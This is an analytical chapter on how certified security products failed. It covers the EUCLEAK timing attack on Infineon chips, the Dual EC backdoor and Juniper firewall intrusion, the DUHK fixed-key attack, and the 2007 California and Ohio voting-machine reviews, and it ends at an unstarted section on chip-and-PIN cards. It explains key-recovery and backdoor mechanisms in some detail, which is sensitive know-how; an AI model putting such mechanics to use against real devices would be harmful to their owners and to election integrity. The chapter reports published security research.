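### EUCLEAK: a secret in the timing

*ROCA* (CRoCS, 2017), the Masaryk group's public notice, advised owners of affected chips to switch to elliptic curves, among other measures. The group had found nothing wrong with the way Infineon's chips generated elliptic-curve keys. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a flaw, present since at least 2010, in how the chips signed with those keys. Roche works at NinjaLab, a small French company that tests secure elements.

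The signing method is ECDSA. The chip holds a permanent private key, d, and draws a new random number k for each signature. From k it calculates a number r, and then

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where h is a digest of the message, n is a public constant, and k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo n. The signature consists of r and s. An attacker who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and calculate the private key:

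d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod n

Infineon's library calculates k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions in which each remainder becomes the next divisor. The number of divisions depends on the secret k. For example, inverting 2 modulo 101 takes two divisions, while inverting 62 takes seven. In Infineon's version, the time each division takes also varies with the difference in length between the two numbers. A chip gives off a faint electromagnetic signal as it works, and Roche could time the separate steps from this signal. With enough of these timings, he could reconstruct k.

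As a precaution, Infineon's chip multiplied k by a random 32-bit number before the inversion, so the timings revealed only the product. But there are only about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, few enough for a computer to search. Infineon eventually fixed this by making the random number as long as k.

Roche began with a card from another manufacturer, the Feitian A22, which has a similar Infineon chip but lets its owner load programs and choose the keys, so he could compare its signals with secrets he already knew. The project took two years with long breaks, and in the summer of 2023 he gave it up as a failure. He resumed early in 2024, and by April he had extracted a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device that people plug into a computer or phone to log in.

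An attacker needs the device for long enough to open the casing and hold a probe over the chip for a few minutes. The computation then took Roche about a day, and he expects better software to bring it under an hour. The probe, oscilloscope and computer cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used a more expensive oscilloscope, which added about €30,000, though he is confident that the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker also needs the victim's password when the token is a second login step, and has to repair the casing to hide the theft. Every online account has its own key, so the attacker has to take a separate measurement for each one.

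The attack is much faster to repeat than to discover. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced it in two weeks.

All YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 are vulnerable, and their owners cannot update the firmware. Roche suspects that the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's own library for these signatures. He recovered keys only from the Feitian card and the YubiKey, but he saw signals consistent with the same flaw on two newer Infineon products, one of them a TPM. Infineon wrote a patch but neither confirmed nor denied his conclusion. The BSI told heise online (*Yubikey cloning attack*) that German identity cards and passports are safe because none combines an Infineon chip with Infineon's library.

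### Eighty evaluations

Roche counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of the affected chips between 2010 and 2024. The TPMs were evaluated at AVA_VAN.4 and the other chips at AVA_VAN.5, the two highest levels. None of these evaluations led to a fix. Yet the varying running time was visible in Roche's early recordings, well before he knew how to exploit it, and it surprised him in such a sensitive operation.

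If each of the 80 evaluations had a 10% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, the probability that all of them would miss it would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. So either the chance was far lower than 10%, or the evaluations were not independent.

If the evaluations were independent and each had a 0.9% chance of finding the flaw, all 80 would miss it about half the time. If the chance were above 3.7%, all 80 would miss it less than one time in twenty. Both rates are low for the most demanding evaluations the standard offers.

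But the evaluations were probably far from independent. The certificates that Roche lists cover only about 19 chip models, many of them certified several times. If evaluators took a fresh look only when a model was new, they had 19 chances to find the flaw. With a 10% chance of finding it each time, they would miss it in all 19 about one time in seven. The 19 models belong to four families, and if evaluators took only one fresh look per family, the flaw would survive two times out of three. A long list of certificates can therefore reflect little examination, as with the repeated proofs of the Wi-Fi handshake.

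The laboratories probably missed the flaw because the published research gave them little reason to look for it. To Roche's knowledge, nobody had published an attack of this kind on the standard form of the extended Euclidean algorithm. Researchers had attacked the binary form, and a 2020 paper described the standard form as one that programmers considered safe and used as a hardened alternative. The 32-bit disguise may have reassured the laboratories further.

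Several attacks gave reason to examine ECDSA in general closely. Minerva and TPM-Fail, both disclosed in 2019, used variations in signing time to recover keys from certified devices. In 2021 Thomas Roche and Victor Lomné extracted a key from Google's Titan login token, which contained an NXP chip. That attack needed about ten hours with the device.

The calculation covers only one flaw, which was chosen because everyone missed it. If laboratories found other weaknesses during those 80 evaluations, Infineon would have fixed them before the certificates were issued, and the public would never have known. The figures therefore cannot show what share of all flaws evaluators catch.

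### The certifiers' response

Roche informed Infineon, the BSI and France's cybersecurity agency in April 2024. Infineon had a working patch by late July, and the BSI certified three TPM versions with corrected firmware in October, according to Secorvo (2024). In heise online's *EUCLEAK*, the BSI said it was still analysing other products and had passed on information through the disclosure process of SOG-IS, the European agreement under which countries recognise each other's certificates. Some products could be updated, but owners of others might have to manage the risk. In these answers, the BSI did not mention any change in how laboratories test.

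heise online adds that the attack is less likely in practice because it takes physical access, costly equipment and technical skill. Roche agrees that it is still safer to log in with a vulnerable YubiKey than without one, since the device's main purpose is to stop phishing. This is sensible advice for users, but it does not excuse the evaluations, because secure elements are meant to withstand a skilled attacker who has the chip in hand. EUCLEAK, like ROCA, was missed within the scope.

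The flawed code is still on the market under new certificates. In the conference slides *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2025) lists twelve certificates issued since he reported the flaw. Three are for the corrected TPMs, and he marks the other nine as covering a vulnerable library. One German certificate in the sec-certs database, at EAL6+ and valid until September 2029, lists three permitted versions of Infineon's library. According to Roche's list, one is fixed and two are vulnerable, so a buyer who finds a product's chip on that certificate still has to ask which version is inside.

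## A weakened random number generator in validated products

As far as anyone knows, the flaws in Infineon's chips were accidents, but many cryptographers suspect that somebody deliberately built a weakness into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US government approved in 2006. Between 2012 and 2015, unknown intruders used this generator to make encrypted traffic readable on FIPS 140-validated equipment from the American company Juniper Networks.

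Computers need more random numbers than they can collect from physical noise, so they start with a small random seed and expand it by a fixed calculation. A program that does this is called a deterministic random bit generator, or DRBG. It keeps a secret number, its state, from which it repeatedly computes output and the next state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate all later output, and therefore any encryption keys made from it.

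### What the tests check

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the American side of FIPS 140 validation, in which laboratories test each algorithm in a module and also examine the module as a whole. A certificate for the Go programming language's encryption module, in NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) database, lists each approved algorithm and its algorithm validation.

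Algorithm testing relies mainly on test vectors, which are fixed inputs paired with the outputs a correct implementation must return. For a random number generator, the laboratory loads a given seed, runs the generator and compares its output with the expected output. Statistical tests look for patterns, such as too many zeros. According to *Verified Correctness and Security of mbedTLS HMAC-DRBG* (2017), neither method guarantees that an outsider can't predict the output.

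Suppose a generator encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key its designer has kept. The output passes any statistical test for randomness, and a correct copy of the generator returns the expected values, but the designer can predict all of them. Test vectors check whether a product matches its specification, so if the specification has a trapdoor, a product has to include it to pass.

Test vectors also fail to detect bad seeding, because the laboratory supplies the seed. The Debian version of Linux had a weak generator for two years after somebody mistakenly deleted a line of code that helped seed it.

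### Two points on a curve

An elliptic curve is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Multiplying a point P by a number n means adding n copies of P. This is easy even when n is enormous, but on a large curve nobody knows a practical way to find n from P and nP.

Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC for short) has two public points, P and Q. If s is the state and x( ) means "the x-coordinate of", each step computes

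output = x(sQ)  
next state = x(sP)

Some number d always satisfies P = dQ. Finding d from P and Q is the problem that nobody can solve, but whoever chose Q could have picked d first and calculated Q to match. That person can take an output, find the point sQ that it came from, and multiply by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of the result is the generator's next state.

A small example uses the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, keeping only remainders after division by 17, with P = (5, 1) and Q = (9, 16). Here P = 4Q, so d is 4. If the state is 2, then 2Q = (7, 11) and the generator outputs 7. Its next state is 6, because 2P = (6, 3). An attacker who sees the 7 finds two points on the curve with that x-coordinate, (7, 6) and (7, 11). Multiplying these by 4 gives (6, 14) and (6, 3), so the next state is 6 either way. The attacker can then calculate that the next output will be 13.

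On the curve that Juniper used, the full-size generator makes this slightly harder because it drops two of the 32 bytes in each x-coordinate from its output. The attacker tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bytes and uses a little of the following output to find the right one.

A standards body can prevent suspicion by deriving Q from a published seed with a fixed scrambling procedure, which makes it infeasible to choose d first. This idea was already familiar. *A kilobit hidden SNFS discrete logarithm computation* (2016) recounts that cryptographers objected to a NIST signature standard in the early 1990s, and that the standard suggests generating its primes from a published seed to guard against trapdoors.

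### Approval, warning and withdrawal

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual EC, according to *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018). *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) reports that the NSA pushed NIST to include it in a standard for the financial industry, and that researchers were voicing doubts by 2005. NIST published it as one of four approved generators in June 2006, after two research papers had found small biases in its output.

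In August 2007, two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed in a short talk at the CRYPTO conference that anyone who knew d, the number relating the generator's two published curve points, could recover the generator's state from a single output. They did not claim that anyone knew d. NIST kept the generator in the standard, and RSA Security kept it as the default in BSAFE, a FIPS-validated software library that other companies built into their products.

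In September 2013 the *New York Times*, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC, acknowledging that the standard included default points "the provenance of which were not described". The June 2015 revision of the standard omits the generator.

According to the public record, the NSA designed and promoted the generator, the standard did not explain where Q came from, and the design allows whoever chose Q to keep d. It is an inference that the agency did keep d and meant to use it. The newspaper article described a 2006 standard with a "fatal weakness" that two Microsoft cryptographers had discovered in 2007. It did not name Dual EC, but the description fits closely.

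Later papers differ on whether the backdoor is confirmed. *Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) treats the Snowden documents as confirmation that the NSA installed one. Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018), in *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, write that the generator may have been designed with a backdoor and that nobody can verify this empirically. The second wording is more accurate because, although the circumstantial case is strong, only producing d would prove that anyone had it.

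### Juniper's second generator

Juniper's ScreenOS software ran its NetScreen firewalls, which also handle virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that companies use between offices. In October 2013, after NIST's withdrawal, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS used Dual EC but had two safeguards: Juniper had generated its own Q, and ScreenOS fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, which produced the device's random numbers. The second safeguard alone would have been enough, because the attack needs raw output from Dual EC.

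On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS that could let an attacker decrypt VPN traffic, but it gave almost no details. Outside researchers compared the patched software with earlier versions, and within five days Matthew Green had described their findings in *on juniper backdoor* (2015). The patch for the VPN problem did little more than change Q, which was puzzling because Q should not have mattered if X9.31 was masking the output.

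Checkoway and colleagues worked backwards from dozens of ScreenOS versions, covering nearly ten years, to reconstruct what the code did. They found that X9.31 had not been running in the default configuration since version 6.2, released in October 2008. When another part of the software asked for random numbers, this happened:

1. The main routine set a counter to 0 and called a second routine to reseed X9.31.
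2. The reseeding routine filled a 32-byte storage area with output from Dual EC and copied it to X9.31 as a new seed and key. It used the same counter for this and left it at 32.
3. The main routine reached a loop that was meant to overwrite the storage area with output from X9.31, eight bytes at a time, until the counter passed 31. The counter was already at 32, so the loop never started.
4. The software took its random numbers from the storage area, which still held the raw output from Dual EC.

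In version 6.1, the counter was local to the main routine, so the reseeding routine could not change it. The error is hard to see. Several experienced researchers knew the routine probably contained a bug but did not find it until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out on Twitter.

Juniper made other changes in the same release that helped an attacker:

| Part of ScreenOS | Version 6.1 | Version 6.2 | Effect |
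|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual EC feeding X9.31 | Whoever knows d has a possible way in |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | The loop is skipped every time |
| Loop counter | Private to the main routine | Shared | Raw Dual EC output leaves the generator |
| VPN nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | An eavesdropper sees enough output (about 26 bytes) |
| Timing of nonces | Made when needed | Made in advance, before the keys | Traffic from a single connection is usually enough |

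At the start of a VPN connection, each device sends an unencrypted nonce and picks a secret number. The two devices derive their encryption keys from these secret numbers. ScreenOS took both the nonce and the secret number from the same generator. An eavesdropper who knew d could use the nonce to recover the generator's state, run the generator forward to get the secret number, and calculate the keys.

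Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this on a Juniper device they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew d, set up three VPN configurations, and decrypted a connection on each using only that connection's recorded traffic. In one configuration, the attacker must also know or guess a password shared by the two ends, but many of these passwords are weak.

### The change in 2012

From 2008 to 2012, only someone who knew d for Juniper's own Q, if anyone did, could have read this traffic. Then somebody gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The altered code first shipped in August and September 2012, so it was already in devices when Juniper assured customers in 2013 that it had generated its own points.

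The intruder also changed the stored answer in ScreenOS's known-answer test, which runs the generator on a fixed input and compares the result with that answer. The device would have failed the test with the new Q and the old answer, but it passed because the intruder had replaced both. The output looked as random as before, so no measurement of it could have revealed the change.

A separate change, in software released in April 2013, let anyone who knew a fixed password take full control of a device. Juniper removed both changes in December 2015, but it dealt with the VPN flaw by restoring its own Q. It did not promise to remove Dual EC altogether until January 2016, after press coverage of the research.

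### What the validation covered

The FIPS validation of ScreenOS covered X9.31 as its random number generator. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues note in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* that Juniper never sought certification for Dual EC. By default, ScreenOS used Dual EC, which had not been validated, instead of X9.31.

Testing X9.31 separately could not reveal that the product skipped it, because such a test checks only whether the routine returns the expected answers. In the reconstructed code, the checks that FIPS requires for repeated X9.31 output are inside the skipped loop, so they would not have run either. Checkoway and colleagues suggest that laboratories trace where a module's random output comes from, or measure which parts of the code run during a test.

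A second programming error left another clue, because it kept the first and thirty-first bytes of a ScreenOS nonce from ever being zero. In 1,000 truly random nonces, about eight of those bytes would be zero, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1 in 2,500. A laboratory that collected nonces from a working device and checked each byte position could have noticed that something other than X9.31 was producing them.

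The case combines three of the failures described earlier. The standard did not address the risk of a trapdoor in Dual EC, since it did not require vendors to show where Q came from. The laboratory failed to notice that the product skipped its X9.31 generator, although this was within the scope of the examination. The intruder then changed Q after the examination. Better testing in 2008 could have stopped the attack, even with Dual EC still in the product, if it had led to a fix that made X9.31 run.

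### Fixed keys in public documents

X9.31 also had a weakness, which Cohney and colleagues found in other companies' products by reading the validation programme's published documents. They named the attack DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys".

The generator dates from 1985. It encrypts the current time T and combines the result with a seed V. If E is encryption with a fixed key and + is XOR, then

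output R = E(E(T) + V)  
next V = E(R + E(T))

Someone who knows the key and sees an output R can calculate the next state V by guessing the timestamp, then check the guess against a second output. Cryptographers published this weakness in 1998, but the standards still did not specify how vendors should generate the key, or require that it be unpredictable.

Every validated module has a public document, called a security policy, that describes how it handles keys. Cohney and colleagues reviewed these documents for hundreds of products that used X9.31. Twelve described a fixed key built into the software, which anyone with a copy could extract.

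In *The DUHK Attack*, Cohney, Heninger and Green tested the attack on FortiGate, Fortinet's line of VPN devices. Its FortiOS 4 software used a key that NIST had printed as an example in its instructions for testing the generator. With that key, the product would have returned the right answers in a laboratory while being insecure for every customer. On recorded VPN handshakes, the attack took about 17 million guesses of the timestamp to recover the generator's state, and about 32 more guesses to find the secret number behind the encryption keys. Internet scans found more than 25,000 vulnerable devices.

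Black-box tests could not have detected this flaw, because the output looks random to anyone without the key. But the laboratories and the validation programme both had documents that gave them reason to question the fixed key. Although the standard did not prohibit fixed keys, reviewers are hard to excuse for approving them after cryptographers had published the weakness.

Fortinet released a patch. Cisco could not find the source code to check whether its Aironet wireless devices, which were on the list, were affected. ViaSat's American branch had no record of its product. NIST had already removed X9.31 from its approved list in January 2016, for reasons it did not publish.

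### FIPS 140 in late 2026

NIST told Cohney and colleagues that it had introduced a five-year limit on validations in 2016 and was working towards automated testing. It also replaced FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3, which took effect in September 2019 but made few major changes to the technical requirements, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST still supports the use of the modules on that list in existing systems.

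*When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports 854 FIPS 140-3 records by December 2026. Validation is slow. The widely used OpenSSL library released software with new algorithms in April 2025 and received a certificate covering them about 19 months later. In slides for an OpenSSL conference, Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules in the review queue and estimated that the programme had about 15 people to handle them. To shorten the queue, the programme planned narrower reviews for some modules, including the simplest software ones.

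Hurst has since applied the DUHK approach to the newer records, reading many security policies together. In *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, he reports that several validated modules depend on U-Boot, a program that starts a device and in some cases checks that its software is genuine. Researchers at Binarly, a company Hurst advises, had recently found flaws in that checking code. A security policy may give the vendor's version number for U-Boot, but a buyer can't tell from that number whether the vendor's modified copy has the flaws.

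### What the code cannot show

Checkoway and colleagues worked out the exact mechanism of the Juniper attack from the firmware, and they dated each change to a particular release by comparing successive versions. They could not identify the intruder from the firmware, and they could not tell how Juniper had generated its original Q, because a Q chosen by someone who kept d looks the same as a random one.

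The 2008 changes are also ambiguous. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made them. Together they made the product vulnerable in a single release, which looks suspicious, but some have plausible innocent explanations. In the researchers' measurements, Dual EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31, so engineers had a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. Nobody has offered a similarly clear reason for sharing the loop counter.

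The researchers say that Juniper's source-code history, bug reports, internal emails and engineers' memories might settle these questions. Congress had a chance to ask for this evidence when the House oversight committee held a hearing on the incident. By November 2018, Juniper had failed or refused to provide further details, either at the hearing or in answer to public questions to its chief security officer.

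## Voting machines that passed federal testing and failed state reviews

Nobody repeated the laboratory examination of Juniper's firewalls, so it is hard to say whether a better one would have caught the fault. There is better evidence for voting machines in the United States, some of which were examined again after private laboratories had tested them against federal standards and passed them. In 2007 California and Ohio gave systems already in use to outside specialists, who found serious security flaws in every one they examined.

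### The federal examination

For years, volunteers ran the federal testing of voting machines. *Sunlight on NASED ITA Reports* (Hall, 2009) describes the qualification programme that the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) set up with the Federal Election Commission. A vendor hired an approved laboratory, which tested the system against the federal Voting System Standards and reported to a NASED committee. States then decided whether to certify the system for their own elections. Vendors treated the test reports as proprietary, and laboratories treated the test plans the same way, so the public could see only a spreadsheet entry with the tested components and a qualification number.

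Two laboratories usually shared the work. Wyle tested the machines voters use, and Ciber tested the central software that election offices use to prepare ballots and add up votes. The standards required vendors to hand over source code, documents and hardware. Hoke and Kettyle (2007), in *Documentation Assessment of the Diebold Voting System*, later reviewed both laboratories' reports on Diebold's system for California. They write that virtually nobody else had been able to evaluate such systems.

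The reviewers considered Wyle's report reasonably thorough. It described the tests and listed the requirements that Wyle had not tested, including one that the system protect votes against improper changes during an election. Ciber's 16-page report on the central software consisted mostly of generalities taken from the standards and did not describe the tests or their results in any detail. Diebold's own account of the safeguards against tampering was a chapter copied from a 1995 Microsoft guide to Windows NT, although the computer it supplied for California's review ran Windows 2000. Ciber still recommended the software for qualification.

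The reports on a system made by Hart InterCivic had similar gaps. Ciber's code review checked things such as naming and comments, but its list of topics did not include buffer overflows, a common error that can let an attacker take over a program by sending it too much data. Wyle marked the requirement for protection against viruses "not tested". Splitting the work between the two laboratories also let some faults through. After a poll worker overrode an error message, Hart's ballot scanner could accept a second ballot without scanning it. Wyle treated that part of the standards as Ciber's responsibility, and California's own consultants found the problem.

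### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

In 2007, California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to re-examine the state's voting systems. The computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner led the work. They assigned each system a team to read the source code, a "red team" to attack the machines, and a team to study the documents. Another team looked at access for disabled voters.

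The review covered systems from Diebold, Hart and Sequoia. According to UCSB, whose researchers attacked the Sequoia machines, 43 of California's 58 counties, with 9 million of the state's 15.7 million registered voters, used these systems. A fourth vendor, ES&S, did not agree to take part until 25 June, which the California Secretary of State considered too late to test the company's InkaVote Plus system.

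Blaze, Cordero and colleagues (2007) received more than 800,000 lines of code for the Sequoia voting system on 7 June and had to report by 20 July. Their *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* estimates that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines an hour, so one complete reading would take 8,000 hours. Eight reviewers working full time for six weeks could have read about a quarter of the code. The team chose the parts that mattered most for security and moved on once they had strong evidence of a weakness. They warned that this approach was unlikely to reveal a deliberately hidden back door.

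Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007) says that the red teams could compromise the security of all three voting systems they tested. Blaze and colleagues found that none of Sequoia's software for transmitting results or installing updates had reliable protection against tampering. A poll worker carrying a memory cartridge back to the election office could change the votes on it. Nearly all the encryption keys were built into the software and were apparently identical in every machine Sequoia shipped, so anyone who got hold of a similar machine in another state could extract the keys that protected California's elections.

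Many of the errors were elementary. *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007) describes a program that "encrypted" a password by adding three letters to the end, and a manufacturer that used its own name as a fixed password.

The most serious finding was that malicious software could spread from one machine to the rest of a county. In outline, an attack would go like this:

1. An attacker installs malicious software on one voting machine, perhaps while it stands unattended overnight in a polling place. On some systems a voter could do this in under a minute while voting.
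2. After the polls close, election workers return the machine's results to the county office, and the malicious software travels with them.
3. The central computer reads the results. A flaw in its software lets the malicious program run there.
4. Before the next election, the county uses the central computer to prepare its voting machines, and the program infects them all.

Locks and guards at polling places are usually meant to limit an intruder to the few machines within reach. This attack requires access to only one machine, because county staff then unknowingly spread it to others.

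### Ohio's EVEREST study

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned a similar study, EVEREST, and released it in December 2007. It covered systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier, as Diebold's voting business was now called. Researchers from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and WebWise Security studied source code and voting machines from September to 7 December, according to the statement that Hall reproduces. The security company MicroSolved (2007) separately attacked the systems for twelve days in November.

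The state also hired SysTest Labs, a federally accredited laboratory. SysTest's *Executive Summary Final Report* (2007) lists its tasks as configuration management, internal controls and performance testing. Its work therefore does not show whether a federally accredited laboratory would have found the security flaws if the state had paid it to look for them.

Daily Scoop Online's *'Critical' flaws in voting systems worry Ohio* (2007) reports that none of the vendors' systems met any of the study's twelve baseline security criteria. Some attacks took very little equipment. BetaNews' *Ohio finds more vulnerabilities in voting systems* (2007) quotes Brunner's office, which gave the example of a magnet and a handheld computer.

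EVEREST added evidence about ES&S, which California had not managed to test in time. Its results for the other vendors were not fully independent of California's, because the two studies shared some researchers. Balzarotti, Banks and colleagues (2008), who worked on both, write that earlier certification had generally tested functions, usability and accessibility, without substantial security testing.

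### Withdrawn and reapproved

On 3 August 2007 Bowen withdrew California's approval of the three systems her teams had examined and reapproved them with conditions. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreen machines only for early voting and to provide one machine per polling place for disabled voters on election day. Election officials also had to count all the paper records from those machines by hand, according to Scoop's *Paper Ballots For California!* Counties could still use Hart's machines for general voting under stricter security and auditing rules. Government Technology reports that the decision affected 21 counties most.

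Bowen also withdrew approval of InkaVote Plus. Reviewers then examined it separately, and she approved it with conditions on 2 January 2008, according to the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* page. No system stayed off the market for long, because counties had to hold elections and had no better machines.

### Why the results differed

| | Federal laboratories | State reviews |
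|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the system meet each requirement? | Can somebody tamper with an election? |
| Access | Source code, documents and machines | The same, with some documents late or missing |
| Payment | Vendor | State |
| Publication | Confidential reports | Public reports, without details that would help attackers |
| Skill | Commercial testing staff | Academic and commercial security specialists |

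The laboratories were entitled to everything the state reviewers received, so better access cannot explain the difference. In some cases the reviewers had less. Hoke and Kettyle, for example, got two important sets of Diebold's technical documents only a week before their report was due. California also measured security against the 2002 federal standards, so stricter standards do not explain the difference either.

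What the laboratories were asked to check explains the missed flaws better than lack of skill or secrecy does. A laboratory can check whether programmers named their variables consistently without considering what a forged cartridge would do. Skill probably mattered too, since someone who has never written an attack is less likely to recognise an opening for one. Secrecy kept outsiders from noticing how little Ciber had written down, but it did not cause the laboratories to miss the flaws.

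The effect of having vendors pay for testing is harder to assess. Vendors may have preferred a laboratory that asked few questions, but they paid both Wyle and Ciber, whose reports on Diebold differed greatly in quality. The states changed who paid, what question the reviewers had to answer, who did the work and the rules for publication all at once, so nobody can separate the effects of these changes. Hall, a long-standing critic of the NASED programme, is not convinced that different people or a different process alone would have prevented the problems. He thinks the technology and the testing methods also needed to improve.

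The flaws had several causes. The laboratories missed some that were within the scope of their testing, and where they skipped a required test, NASED qualified the system without that evidence. Sequoia pointed out that the standards allowed its fixed encryption keys, so that flaw was a gap in the standards. Diebold's system also appeared to differ from the one the laboratories and the state had examined. Hoke and Kettyle compared the certified configuration with the one the company supplied for the review, and found an uncertified component and largely disabled security settings.

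California had a chance to catch the problems earlier. In a report dated 14 February 2006, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) examined a part of Diebold's software that the federal laboratories had not thoroughly tested. They did so partly because the Finnish investigator Harri Hursti had demonstrated an attack in Florida using a memory card. The state certified Diebold's system three days after the report's date. Hoke and Kettyle considered California's testing arguably more thorough than the laboratories', but the available records showed no sign of independent source-code testing.

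### The vendors' reply

The vendors objected that the reviewers had access no real attacker would have. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) compared the red team to burglars attacking a bank vault after somebody had removed the front door, the guard, the tellers and the alarm. Counties use cameras, locked warehouses and numbered seals, and they test machines before each election. Sequoia also argued that any successful attack would show up in the paper record that voters check, or in audits that compare paper with the electronic count.

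This criticism is partly fair, because the reviews did not estimate the probability of a successful attack on a real election. The contract for Bishop's teams required them to assume that no protective procedures were in place, and Blaze and colleagues did not study how counties used the machines. They agree that judging the risk in any particular county would require a separate study.

Federal qualification was supposed to cover the equipment, and procedures can compensate for weak equipment only if the people using it know what to do. According to Blaze and colleagues, many of Sequoia's physical safeguards seemed designed on the assumption that the software was much more secure than it was. Diebold had given Ciber strict security policies that it said customers would have to follow, but its manuals for counties contained much weaker ones. A county could have followed its manual without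 meeting the conditions under which Ciber had approved the system.

The complaint about source code does not apply to every attack. ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security* quotes a finding that some attacks on Sequoia's machines required no knowledge of the code. Blaze (2007) argues that the later code reviews answered the charge that the red teams' tests were unrealistic, because the reviews confirmed that the built-in protections did not work properly.

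The vendors' best argument is paper records, which Bishop and Wagner also recommend. Paper helps only when voters check it and officials compare it with the count. In 2007 only 16 states required both a paper record and an audit after each election. Blaze and colleagues add that even rigorous audits might have trouble detecting some attacks.

Election officials had a more practical objection. Steve Weir, president of the state association of election clerks, told the Los Angeles Times that Bowen's restrictions would require tens of millions more paper ballots at short notice. He expected delays and possibly chaos at the polls, which can also damage confidence in an election.

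The reviewers studied code, documents and machines in secure rooms, and showed that certain attacks were possible. They did not investigate past elections, so their findings are not evidence that anybody changed a result. To find out whether somebody has used one of these attacks, investigators need evidence from the election itself, such as paper ballots that do not match the electronic count.

### Ciber and the new federal programme

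By the time of the state reviews, the federal government was already replacing the NASED programme. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 made a new agency, the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), responsible for certifying voting systems and accrediting laboratories (Wilkey, 2007, *Approval to Terminate the Review of CIBER's application*). In July 2006 the EAC adopted an interim programme to let existing laboratories continue working, and sent an assessor to Ciber and Wyle in Huntsville, Alabama.

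Freeman's *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report* (2006) found that Ciber's testing operation was a small branch office that could not follow its own quality procedures. It had no standard test methods and used either the vendor's tests or new ones written for each product. When Freeman compared Ciber's reports with Wyle's, he found that neither laboratory had run some tests because each expected the other to do them. He concluded that Ciber "has not shown the resources to provide a reliable product".

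Ciber had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems. The EAC barred it from approving new machines in the summer of 2006 but did not announce this. *U.S. Bars Lab From Testing Electronic Voting* (Drew, 2007) made the ban public the following January. For about six months, states that relied on Ciber's work lacked this information when judging how far to trust it.

Ciber never obtained interim accreditation. The Election Assistance Commission (2007) ended its application in June 2007. The official reason was that Ciber had not reported a change in key staff, though the agency also mentioned the earlier failings. Ciber later passed an assessment by NIST's laboratory accreditation programme, according to Government Technology's *CIBER Granted Voting System Testing Accreditation*.

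That assessment is part of the permanent system. NIST examines and recommends laboratories, and the EAC makes its own checks before voting on accreditation. Hancock (2007), in *Testimony Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission*, names iBeta and SysTest as the first two laboratories NIST recommended. The EAC also publishes test plans and test reports, which Hall considers a major improvement. Ciber's older reports became public only through a freedom-of-information request.

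The testing laboratories promise little in their reports. In its *Test Report of EAC 2005 VVSG Certification Testing* (2017) on an ES&S system, National Technical Systems states that nobody should rely on the report as an endorsement of the equipment, and that the client approved the test specifications or procedures.

### ImageCast X and the newest guidelines

Outside researchers have also found serious flaws in equipment certified under the new programme. The ImageCast X is a touchscreen device on which voters mark their ballots, part of a Dominion voting system that the EAC had certified. According to the California Secretary of State's *CISA Advisory* (2022), vulnerabilities in it were reported by J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, who had worked on California's review of Diebold, and a colleague from Auburn University. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Releases Advisory on Flaws in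 Dominion Voting Machines* lists nine, including faults in how the device checks digital signatures, which are meant to show that files are genuine. SoS-VO's *CISA Issues Vulnerability Advisory For Select Dominion Voting Equipment, Urges Updates* reports affected machines in roughly a dozen states.

In June 2022, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an advisory, *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X*. CISA advised officials to reduce the risks as soon as possible, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in an election. To exploit them, an attacker would need physical access to a device, access to the central election software, or a way to alter files before officials loaded them onto the machines. CISA added that election offices could prevent or detect such attacks by carefully applying the technical,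 physical and operational measures it recommended.

The Election Assistance Commission (2022) warned in its notice that other versions and other manufacturers' systems might contain similar undiscovered flaws. The agency evidently does not treat its certificates as proof that a system is secure, though one case is not enough to tell whether the new programme catches more flaws than the old one did.

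The EAC adopted its newest guidelines, version 2.0, in February 2021. They require voting systems to be "software independent", meaning that an undetected software error must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. In practice this usually requires paper records that officials can check. In 2025, Hart's Verity Vanguard became the first system certified to these guidelines. Systems certified to earlier versions kept their certificates when the new guidelines took effect.

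## Chip-and-PIN cards: attacks, fraud and disputed transactions

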